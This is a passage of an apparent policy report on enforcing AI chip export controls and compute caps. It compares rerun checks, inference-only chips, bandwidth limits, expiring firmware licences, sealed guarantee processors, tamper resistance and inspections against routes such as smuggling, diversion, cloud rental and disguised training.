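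With accurate logs, this becomes a pass-or-fail test with no tolerance for the operator to exploit. It can also reveal a false batch size, because processing more requests together often changes the rounding. But Cankaya found that this effect disappeared when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so a rerun of a long prompt might match even if the operator had left other requests out of the log.

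Rerunning answers requires access that ordinary customers don't have. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) says the checker needs the model's parameters, the readable prompt and the random numbers. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the parameters private, but *FlashProve-Next* cites proofs that take about 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to the time spent reading prompts. These proofs also cover a simplified version of the model's arithmetic instead of the calculation that produced the answer.

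### What confirmed answers leave unexplained

Invented answers would be easy to catch. If the company with 10,000 H100s made up 40 per cent of its answers to account for the missing 4,000 chips, rerunning six answers at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented answer. The company would be harder to catch if it logged only real answers and exaggerated how long they took. Suppose it says that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second when the chips can actually produce 1,500. A third of the chips' time would then be free for hidden training. In a month, that would allow 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

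Inspectors may find it harder to estimate how fast inference should run than how fast training should, because inference speed depends on prompt length, the number of users and the promised response time. They could measure the operator's own system at full load during a visit, but the operator would have a reason to slow it down. Quiet periods also leave real spare capacity, which the operator has to account for separately.

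A rerun also doesn't show what an answer was used for. The company could send prompts to its own chatbot and use the answers for reinforcement learning, and every answer would pass the check. Network taps could show whether the answers left the building, and customer records who requested them.

### Inference-only chips and slow links

Another approach is to give operators hardware that serves models well but trains them badly. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that need early development. A designer could leave out fast links, reduce the memory or support only very short number formats. But the backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass, so a chip that is good at one can usually do the other. Building a model's parameters permanently into the circuits would be a much stronger barrier, but the owner would have to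 replace the chip to update the model. Inference-only chips would also not affect the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already in use.

Slow network links could hinder training while still allowing inference, and they could work with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections among them but a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group would need to send only about 8 megabits a second. At that speed, sending one full set of gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters would take 38 hours, whereas ordinary training exchanges them every few seconds. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they wouldn't have to see the operator's code.

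The bandwidth limit suits text better than images or video, which need much faster connections. It also doesn't prevent training within a group of chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, so the bandwidth limit would help to enforce a cap of 10^25 operations but not one of 10^24.

Both kinds of hardware are least effective against reinforcement learning. An inference-only chip could generate answers for a training cluster elsewhere, and a slow link would let them through because they look the same as answers to customers. The slow link would still delay the new parameters that the cluster sends back. At 8 megabits a second in each direction, a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 38 hours to arrive, so the group would have to generate answers with an outdated version unless the operator found a way to send much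 less data.

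## Limits on use enforced by the chip itself

Most of the on-chip functions described so far only give the enforcer evidence, such as a signed reply or a saved hash, which somebody then has to read and act on. A restricting function slows or stops the chip automatically when some condition isn't met.

Licences that expire matter most when officials are slow. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the on-site check, and nothing in the company's chips would have stopped them running in the meantime. If the chips had needed a new licence every three months, officials would have had to approve them at least five times in that period, and the chips would have stopped if officials had done nothing. Expiring licences also have a technical advantage over a command to stop. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out, the owner controls what reaches the chip and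 could block the command.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing makes a chip stop unless its owner keeps supplying new licences. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence to it as a file. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that manufacturers could add through a firmware update:

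1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips.
2. The regulator signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
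4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. It counts down as it runs. At zero it stops until it receives another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six and a half days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a slightly less strict design from RAND, a US research organisation, in which chips would fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance when a licence expired.

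The permanent record in step 4 stops an owner from using one licence repeatedly, but it takes up scarce memory. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare for the record. If each licence used one of 100 bits, weekly licences would last the chip less than two years and monthly ones about eight. Longer licences save memory but give a smuggler more time to use a chip before it needs a new licence. Owners could also stockpile licences in case they are later refused new ones, so Petrie suggests issuing more only after owners prove that their chips have used the old ones.

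Counting cycles measures how long a chip runs, not what it computes, so this design can't tell training from inference. A meter could count arithmetic operations instead, but it would still count a chatbot's answers along with training. The H100 already has counters for these operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak against an owner who wants to cheat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes budgets of operations as a "pause button" that would let governments halt large projects by refusing to renew their budgets.

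Licensing would be most useful against smuggling and diversion, but only if the regulator knew which licences to withhold. A company in Johor could request licences for chips it had already sent to Shenzhen, then forward the licence files there. Requiring each chip to answer a new location check with every request would make that much harder. The regulator could also ask cloud providers for customer records before renewing licences, though it might not detect false records. An undeclared cluster would stop when its licences ran out, unless its owner obtained more by claiming that the chips were somewhere else.

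Public documents suggest that the H100 has the basic security features Petrie's design needs, but the licensing firmware, the service that issues licences and the legal power to require them would all be new. In April 2026, two years after Petrie's proposal, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated a version that could withstand attack by a state as needing research.

### Fast links only within a fixed set

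A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with chips outside the group. The aim is to let customers run ordinary jobs while preventing them from combining many small purchases into a large training cluster.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to use encryption to enforce a list of approved partners for each chip. Each chip makes a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, in encrypted form, only to its approved partners. Other chips may receive the data but can't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power. A design with a fixed set of partners would add a slow channel for communicating with everything outside the set. One proposal, which grew out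 of a BIS request for comment, would limit that channel to 1 gigabyte per second.

Suppose a smuggler collected 1,000 chips from 125 buyers who each had a set of eight. He would have 125 small clusters that couldn't work together in the ordinary way. But if he diverted a whole rack of 72 chips that belonged to one set, it would work as well in China as in Malaysia. A cloud customer who rented a complete set wouldn't notice the restriction. Fixed sets therefore limit undeclared clusters and large training runs, but do little to control who uses the chips or where.

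Low-bandwidth training is the main threat to this design. The sites that trained Covenant-72B were assumed to upload at 110 megabits per second, and a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would allow about 70 times that speed. With Covenant-72B's training method, memory would limit a set of eight H100s to models of about 40 billion parameters, but the method used for Pluralis-8B would not have that limit. A bandwidth limit strict enough to stop such runs would also hinder lawful scientific computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published an analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without hindering other large jobs.

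Fast links within a group of chips are standard today, and the H100 can encrypt some of its traffic. No chip yet enforces a low speed limit on links to chips outside the group. Five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared still include restrictions on bandwidth or delay, while four include kill switches and three offline licensing.

### A sealed processor that checks agreed rules

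The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious of the three designs. It would use the signed "receipts" described earlier to enforce rules as well as report on compliance:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor.
2. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can read and encrypt them.
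3. The guarantee processor records how many operations went into each result. If the result goes to another sealed chip, the record goes with it.
4. Before a new operation, it compares the running total with the rules and blocks the operation if it would break them.
5. The parties that set the rules can change them through a signed firmware update. If the owner doesn't install updates within a fixed time, such as three months, the guarantee processor stops the chip.

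Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and a developer trains two halves of a model separately, using 6 × 10^24 operations for each. The chips allow both runs, but they block the developer from merging the halves because the combined total, 1.2 × 10^25, exceeds the cap.

Because the record tracks the computation itself, a developer couldn't avoid the cap by calling a training run "inference". The total could also include the operations used to generate synthetic data, as long as they ran on a sealed chip. A developer could still train several models, each below the cap, and combine their answers in one service. To detect this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that regulators look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

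Sealed chips could also block smuggling by running only when they can confirm that they are in a permitted place. But they can't detect who ultimately benefits from a job, or whether a customer who searches software for security flaws intends to fix them or exploit them. Cloud providers would therefore still have to check their customers.

The existing parts are modest. Companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are building signed records of training using the secure modes in current processors, and an early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use. Engineers still have to design the enclosure, a guarantee processor fast enough to keep up, and rules precise enough for a machine to check. Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a possible shortcut, because it already handles traffic between servers and an operator can replace it without a redesign of the AI chip.

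### Resisting an owner who can open the chip

All three designs have to work while the chip is in the hands of someone who may want to defeat them and has unlimited time and physical access. They rely on several layers of protection:

- Secure boot lets the chip run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature.
- Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up. It stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that has no restrictions.
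- A secret key stored in the chip lets it prove its identity, so that one licence can't serve thousands of chips.
- A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if somebody opens it. A tamper-responsive one also erases the keys or permanently disables the chip.

Which evasion routes a design can block depends on whether its enclosure only shows signs of tampering or also responds to it. Tamper marks are useful at a lawful data centre, where an inspector may see them, but not on chips that have disappeared into China, where the new owner doesn't mind leaving evidence. On those chips, the enclosure has to respond to tampering by destroying something the owner needs before he can reach it.

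Past attacks give little reason to trust any single layer. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, the secure enclave in many Intel processors, and some of the flaws could be exploited without physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue reported extracting attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on such processors, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't claim the feature withstands sophisticated physical tampering.

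Mistakes can be as damaging as attacks. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them. Petrie warns that a single flawed version of signed firmware could remove the limits on every chip that still accepts it.

Stronger protection exists for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four security modules on sale with the highest US government rating for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Adapting the modules' enclosures to AI chips is hard because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and attackers could get in through any opening for air or coolant. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, but they can't estimate the cost per chip.

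The cost of removing a chip's restriction matters more than whether removal is possible. If it took $2,000 of work on each chip, it would add only about 6 per cent to the $35,000 price of an H100, a small part of a smuggler's usual markup. Exploiting a software flaw could cost even less per chip. If the flaw cost $10 million to find, that would be $1,000 a chip for the first 10,000 and almost nothing for the next 10,000. To deter smugglers, a design needs to make each chip slow and expensive to unlock, even for someone who has unlocked many before.

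*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for a valid licence and can halt an essential function, so an attacker would have to deal with them separately. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

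### Costs, timelines and the 2027 bill

Estimates of how long these designs would take depend mostly on whether they need new hardware.

| Design | Source | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware update | Petrie | 6 months to build a robust version; in use within a year |
| Full on-chip metering | CNAS, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
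| FlexHEG built into new chips | Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years to add to chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |

If manufacturers began work on built-in flexHEGs in January 2027, chips containing them would replace other chips in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

The price is even less certain. Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers might accept an increase of 1 to 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong political support. For 10,000 H100s at $350 million, those increases would come to $3.5 million to $7 million, $17.5 million and $70 million. These figures are targets for the designers, not estimates of what the hardware would cost.

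According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster's planned 2027 bill would make operating licences a legal requirement. In 2025, HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* described an earlier Foster proposal that included "boot locks". The planned bill's effect would depend on details he has not yet published, especially how long a licence lasts, who signs it and how well the chip must resist tampering.

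### Objections to remote disabling

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile actors. Petrie's design avoids part of this risk because it has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips but couldn't shut down lawful ones. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough to license a chip.

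A saboteur could still attack the service that issues licences, or get a malicious firmware update signed. Long licences limit the damage from an attack on the service. If owners renewed 90-day licences on staggered dates and kept no spares, a week-long failure of the service would stop about 8 per cent of their chips, while with one-week licences it would stop all of them. However, a diverted chip with a 90-day licence could keep running for up to three months. Compulsory firmware updates are harder to defend, because an attacker who controlled the signing process could reach every chip that installed them.

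Manufacturers also fear losing sales, since buyers abroad may prefer a slower chip that no foreign government can turn off. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, agrees that requiring these features on every exported chip could backfire because many are "not yet commercially viable". He would instead reward their use with easier exports. Under the now-repealed AI Diffusion Rule, he proposed letting companies in less trusted countries buy 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. CNAS (2024) also recommended using export licences as an incentive. BIS could make a similar offer to buyers in the five countries covered by the Remote Access Rule.

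Supporters disagree about where licensing can be relied on. Petrie suggests that it might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude, possibly including some in China. Burga would not rely on it in China or Russia, where the state could help remove the restriction. Burga's caution seems justified for now, given the record of attacks on secure hardware.

The political objection is that whoever issues the licences gains power over everyone who needs them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this "a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable". Even *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". As safeguards, the paper proposes requiring several major states to approve the rules, or having the chips report without enforcing anything. It also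 proposes a permanent "baseline ruleset" to guarantee that small clusters and approved models keep working when a licence expires.

These safeguards suit a treaty better than US export controls. The US government would be reluctant to let other governments overrule its decisions about who may use American chips, so a buyer in Malaysia would have to trust the United States alone. A baseline ruleset would give that buyer some protection, but any loophole in it would be hard to close later, because the chip's owner could refuse the update.

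Honest owners also worry about faults. A tamper sensor that reacts to vibration or a failing battery could destroy a working chip. If this happened to one chip in a thousand each year, a site with 100,000 H100s would lose about $3.5 million worth of them annually. A missed licence renewal could cost more, because one stopped chip can hold up thousands of others in the same training run. To reduce that risk, chips could hold several licences at once, warn the owner before the last one expires, and slow down instead of stopping. Self-destruction is harder to make safe, because a delay long enough for the owner to report a false alarm would also let a smuggler finish removing the lock.

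## Which gaps only hardware can close

On-chip functions are costly to develop and risky to impose, so the case for them depends on what other mechanisms cannot detect. The table shows what each mechanism can reveal about each evasion route if it works as designed and the enforcer has the access it needs. "Direct" means it can reveal the breach itself or show that something the owner declared is false. "Clue" means it can reveal a sign that justifies investigation but could also come from lawful conduct. "Blind" means it would normally reveal nothing. Inspections include the cameras, power meters and network taps that inspectors install inside a facility, while site monitoring covers only signs that can be observed from outside.

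| Evasion route | On-chip mechanisms | Inspections | Cloud KYC | Site monitoring | Supply-chain checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Clue | Direct | Blind | Clue | Direct |
| Diversion | Clue | Direct | Blind | Clue | Clue |
| Front-company foundry orders | Blind | Clue | Blind | Blind | Direct |
| Weaker-chip clusters | Blind | Clue | Blind | Clue | Clue |
| Undeclared clusters | Clue | Direct | Blind | Clue | Clue |
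| Cloud rental | Blind | Clue | Direct | Blind | Clue |
| Misuse of declared facilities | Direct | Direct | Clue | Clue | Blind |
| Training presented as inference | Direct | Direct | Clue | Clue | Blind |

Some of these marks are open to dispute. On-chip mechanisms are rated only "clue" for smuggling and diversion because a fast signed reply proves that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply or silence doesn't prove that it has left. A law could change this by making it an offence to miss the reply deadline. An undeclared cluster in a permitted country could pass the location check.

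The two "direct" marks for on-chip mechanisms depend on functions that nobody has deployed at scale, such as saved hashes and protected operation counts. The readings that chips report today would justify only a "clue" mark.

Supply-chain checks can catch smuggling directly, for example with a tracker hidden in a shipment. They are weaker against diversion because the seller's records may end with an honest sale. Inspectors could recognise a large cluster of gaming cards in one hall, but a site with 37 cards looks lawful until someone links it to the other sites. In a rented data centre, inspectors can't learn anything about the customers by counting chips, but they might from contracts and usage logs.

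Inspections have five "direct" marks, the most of any mechanism. On-chip mechanisms have two, both for routes that inspections also detect directly. If inspectors could go everywhere and examine everything, enforcers wouldn't need on-chip mechanisms for any route. Without inspections, enforcers would have only clues to diversion and undeclared clusters, and on-chip mechanisms would provide the only direct evidence of what a declared facility had run. Clusters of weaker chips have no "direct" mark, and on-chip mechanisms don't help with them.

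### The argument for hardware

The argument that a gap needs on-chip hardware has five premises:

1. The fact that decides whether someone has broken the rule doesn't appear in records, and nobody can observe it from outside the chip.
2. Nobody who knows the fact will reveal it.
3. The chip's report stays accurate even if the owner tries to falsify it.
4. Enough of the relevant chips carry the mechanism.
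5. Someone acts on the report, or the chip acts by itself.

Premises 1 and 2 establish that other mechanisms fail, and premises 3 to 5 that hardware would succeed. All five must hold for the same chips at the same time. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only 33 per cent.

### Is the fact really hidden?

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. On this view, a chip's location is hidden only because inspectors aren't allowed in.

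The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let a US-headquartered company's own certification replace audits or timed replies, but only if the Commerce Secretary found that the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips.

But inspectors need permission, and a government that refuses them might still accept timed replies, which require no visit and, as Scher and Thiergart note, may reveal only a chip's general location. Such a government could order owners to disconnect their chips, so the seller would have to supply more chips only if the replies continued. The premise therefore holds only where inspectors can't go, or where letting them in would cost more than the hardware.

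### Will anyone talk?

Large AI projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. OpenAI described 85 of the GPT-4 contributors as core. If each of them had the 1 per cent yearly chance of reporting a violation assumed earlier, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 57 per cent.

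Defeating an on-chip mechanism also takes people, who must find a flaw, open the chips or slip an altered design into production. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Informants could therefore expose an attack on the hardware as well as the violation it was meant to hide.

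This objection is much weaker against a small smuggling ring. A broker who diverts a thousand chips might need ten people, all of whom profit from the deal. If each has the same 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. Rewards could raise that chance. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers. A state can also limit a violation to a few vetted, closely watched people. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

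### Can the report withstand a hostile owner?

The poor record of hardware security is a serious problem for the argument. An expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a processor dedicated to protecting keys) it had got hold of. This is one person's account, and it conflicts with the fact that nobody has publicly broken the four highly rated modules described earlier. The broader record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies.

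Companies also pay little for reports of security flaws. Baker and colleagues found that even those with reward programmes seldom offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw, about the price of three H100s. A flaw that unlocked thousands of chips could be worth millions to a smuggler.

A treaty partner would have to worry about a chip's manufacturer as well as its owner. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique protects well enough against attacks on chip production. It recommends combining several techniques, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

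Chip designers can make their chips more secure if they have reason to. For example, publicly known methods of removing the iPhone's software restrictions now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. A location check that doesn't resist every attack can still deter a smuggler who would need to defeat it on thousands of chips.

However, Baker and colleagues point out that if a chip's security only reveals tampering, inspectors have to check random samples of chips for signs of it. On-chip mechanisms are most needed where inspectors can't go, but there the chip has to prevent tampering altogether, and that is the kind of security engineers are furthest from building.

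### How many chips would carry the mechanism?

Location checks could quickly cover more chips. Petrie told AI Frontiers that a firmware update could add timed replies to many Nvidia chips already in use. Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. These would make up about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count if they were all H100s, or about 1.1 per cent if they were all B300s, which count as about 2.3 H100s each at 8-bit speed.

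At first, almost no chips would have the functions that need new circuits or a sealed enclosure. The share of chips with them would then depend on how fast the stock grows and how long chips last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years.

The table shows how much of the world's AI computing power would still lack a new function if every chip sold from a certain date had it. The rows with growth assume that all chips stay in use. The other rows assume that computing power is spread evenly across chips of every age.

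| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock triples each year | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Stock doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| No growth; chips last six years | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| No growth; chips last three years | 67% | 33% | 0% |

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the B300, one of the faster chips in the table, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the slower H100 brought in less than 10 per cent.

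But a falling share can be misleading, because the old chips still exist. If 20.2 million H100-equivalents lacked the function when it was introduced, nearly all of them could still be running a year later, however much the total had grown. A hidden cluster of 10,000, about one in every two thousand, could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. New hardware would soon cover most of the computing power at the frontier, but enforcing a fixed cap of 10^25 operations would take much longer.

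Replacing the old chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding hardware to existing servers may be cheaper. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one form of flexHEG, the sealed processor that checks agreed rules, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

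Chinese-made chips are outside the reach of a US requirement. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart with less detail than Epoch AI's own data, gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
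| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Huawei's share looks small, but one quarter's shipments, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could together perform 10^25 operations in a little over two days. The true Chinese share is probably higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data cover the same five designers and so leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, but that figure doesn't fill the gap because it counts chips by owner and includes foreign chips.

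How much Huawei's cooperation matters depends on the rule. The US doesn't need it to detect the diversion of export-controlled Nvidia chips, but enforcing a worldwide cap on training would require it, because a developer could otherwise train its model on Huawei chips.

### Who acts on the report?

Better information can overwhelm an agency that already has more leads than it can follow up. AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded and doubts that it could act on every report without more staff. At the fault rate used earlier, about 22,500 chips in a monitored stock of five million would fail and stop reporting each year. That is 15 times the number of end-use checks BIS makes across all kinds of goods, though one visit could settle many cases at the same site.

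The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). It would not add investigators to handle the extra reports.

A manufacturer could respond to silent chips by refusing further sales, and expiring licences would stop the chips without anyone having to investigate. But licences give their issuer power over the owner. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise for treaties:

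1. The inspected state issues licences to its own chips, using a small number of approved licensing chips.
2. The other side's inspectors monitor every message to and from the licensing chips.
3. The inspectors therefore learn about every licence but can't refuse one.
4. Any chip without a licence stops working.

The operator of a hidden cluster would have to disclose it or let it shut down, and no foreign government could turn off a lawful cluster. A saboteur could still attack the licensing chips, so the state would keep backups in secure places. This design also needs inspectors, though only at a few sites.

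### Testing the argument on each route

Hardware reporting can't close the gap for foundry orders, because a barred company that designs its own chips would leave the reporting function out. It also can't cover clusters of gaming cards, because the cards already in use have no suitable identity check.

Closing the cloud rental gap doesn't require hardware, because the provider knows who its customer is or can ask. The Remote Access Rule also covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a shell company deceives the provider, the chip can't reveal the deception, because it has no information about who owns the customer.

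Smuggling usually leaves evidence with sellers, shippers and banks, and timed replies can add to that evidence only once the chips are running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the replies as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

The strongest case for hardware enforcement is diversion from a country that refuses inspectors. Suppose a company there lawfully buys 5,000 H100s and later sells 2,000 of them to a buyer in China. The government keeps US officials out, the company's staff stay silent, and its electricity use falls by an amount that a quiet month could explain. If every chip had to respond to location checks from landmark servers, the checks would confirm that only 3,000 were still in the area. Nvidia could add this function through firmware and stop supplying the company until it accounted for the other 2,000.

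Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that anyone who refuses an inspection is guilty, which would let an enforcer do without timed replies from the chips. That works well when the owner decides whether to allow the inspection. When a government refuses on behalf of every owner in the country, the presumption punishes honest companies along with the smuggler. Timed replies would let honest companies show where their chips are, but would be less reliable if the buyer in China had the state's help to extract keys from the chips.

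The argument for using hardware to detect undeclared clusters is much stronger for new chips than for existing ones. The operator of a cluster of licensed chips would eventually have to request new licences, but a cluster built from existing chips could keep running without them.

Detecting disguised training may require on-chip records, depending on how accurate monitors outside the chip are and how low the compute cap is. Baker and colleagues expect network taps and power meters to leave larger margins of error than on-chip records. With the best power-meter result described earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide up to about 9 × 10^25 operations in six months. That is nine times a cap of 10^25 but less than a tenth of a cap of 10^27. On-chip records may therefore be necessary for the lower cap, while outside monitors might be enough for the higher one.

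### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how far these methods can replace one another. They reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers, each a set of similar methods that could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

- Security features in AI chips
- Network taps that record the data exchanged between chips
- Sensors, such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work
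- Whistleblower programmes
- Interviews with staff
- National intelligence work

A set of methods counts as a layer only if it can confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, check that this work follows the rules, find undeclared work at known sites and find hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues therefore treat on-chip mechanisms as one way to verify an agreement, but not an indispensable one. They consider whistleblower programmes the most ready to use but can't say how effective these would be. They expect violators to find ways round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

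The layers also cannot fully replace one another. Chips that block forbidden work can deal with hidden clusters only after someone has ensured that every chip has this function. Enforcers would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably through informants, intelligence and satellite images.

Six layers give much less protection if they fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 98 per cent. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that depend on people, and a flaw in shared security hardware could defeat all three technical ones. If the layers within each group always failed together, the chance of detection would be 75 per cent, the same as with only two independent layers. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent",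 but most of the designs they are judging don't exist yet.

Other researchers give hardware a larger role. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealed processors that check and enforce most of an agreement automatically, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes limiting developers to budgets of operations. These designs could enforce rules continuously and reveal less to inspectors, if the hardware resists attack. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, think inspectors with the power to shut down a facility could prevent violations there even if every other check left doubts. They think automated checks make an agreement cheaper and more acceptable because lawful work can continue.

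On the evidence so far, Koopmanschap and Barten's view is more convincing for facilities that inspectors can enter, but it doesn't help with those they can't enter or don't know about.

### How closing one route increases the use of others

Someone who wants forbidden computing power can choose the route that enforcers watch least. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance of detecting it on that route, however closely the others are watched.

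Suppose the chance of being caught is 10 per cent for renting, 25 per cent for diversion and 40 per cent for ordering from a foundry. A buyer who cares only about avoiding detection will rent. If better customer checks raise the chance of being caught renting to 60 per cent, he will switch to diversion, and his chance of being caught will rise from 10 to 25 per cent. Any money spent on raising the chance for renting above 25 per cent is wasted unless diversion also becomes riskier.

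The growth of cloud rental in South-East Asia may be an example. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for advanced chips fell in China as it rose in neighbouring countries, and companies had little reason to divert chips when renting appeared to be legal. This is a law firm's interpretation, and those countries might have built many of the data centres anyway. But it fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement that the Remote Access Rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

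Restricting rentals could now push some customers back towards smuggled chips, and the cost may not stop them. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $16.6 million at the price assumed earlier. Buying the same number at 1.5 to 2 times their normal price would cost about $40 million to $53 million. Spread over four years, that is $10 million to $13 million a year, before electricity, buildings and staff. But the buyer would need much more money upfront and would have to trust a smuggler to deliver working chips.

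On-chip mechanisms would also shift demand. Location checks on Nvidia chips would make diversion riskier but wouldn't affect rentals, because the chips stay where they are. Limits on what new chips can compute would raise the value of older chips, gaming cards and Huawei processors. Each of these alternatives has drawbacks, such as higher power use, slower links or limited supply, so closing a route can reduce total evasion even if many buyers switch.

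Rules that cover several evasion routes at once leave fewer alternatives. Morrison Foerster describes the Remote Access Rule as combining controls on rentals, shipments to five countries and foundry orders. The Senate's defence bill would add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act now includes White House provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres. The Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which could limit the supply of Chinese-made chips to buyers who can no longer get American ones. None of these measures would do much about clusters of gaming cards, and the Remote Access Rule still doesn't cover rentals inside the United States.
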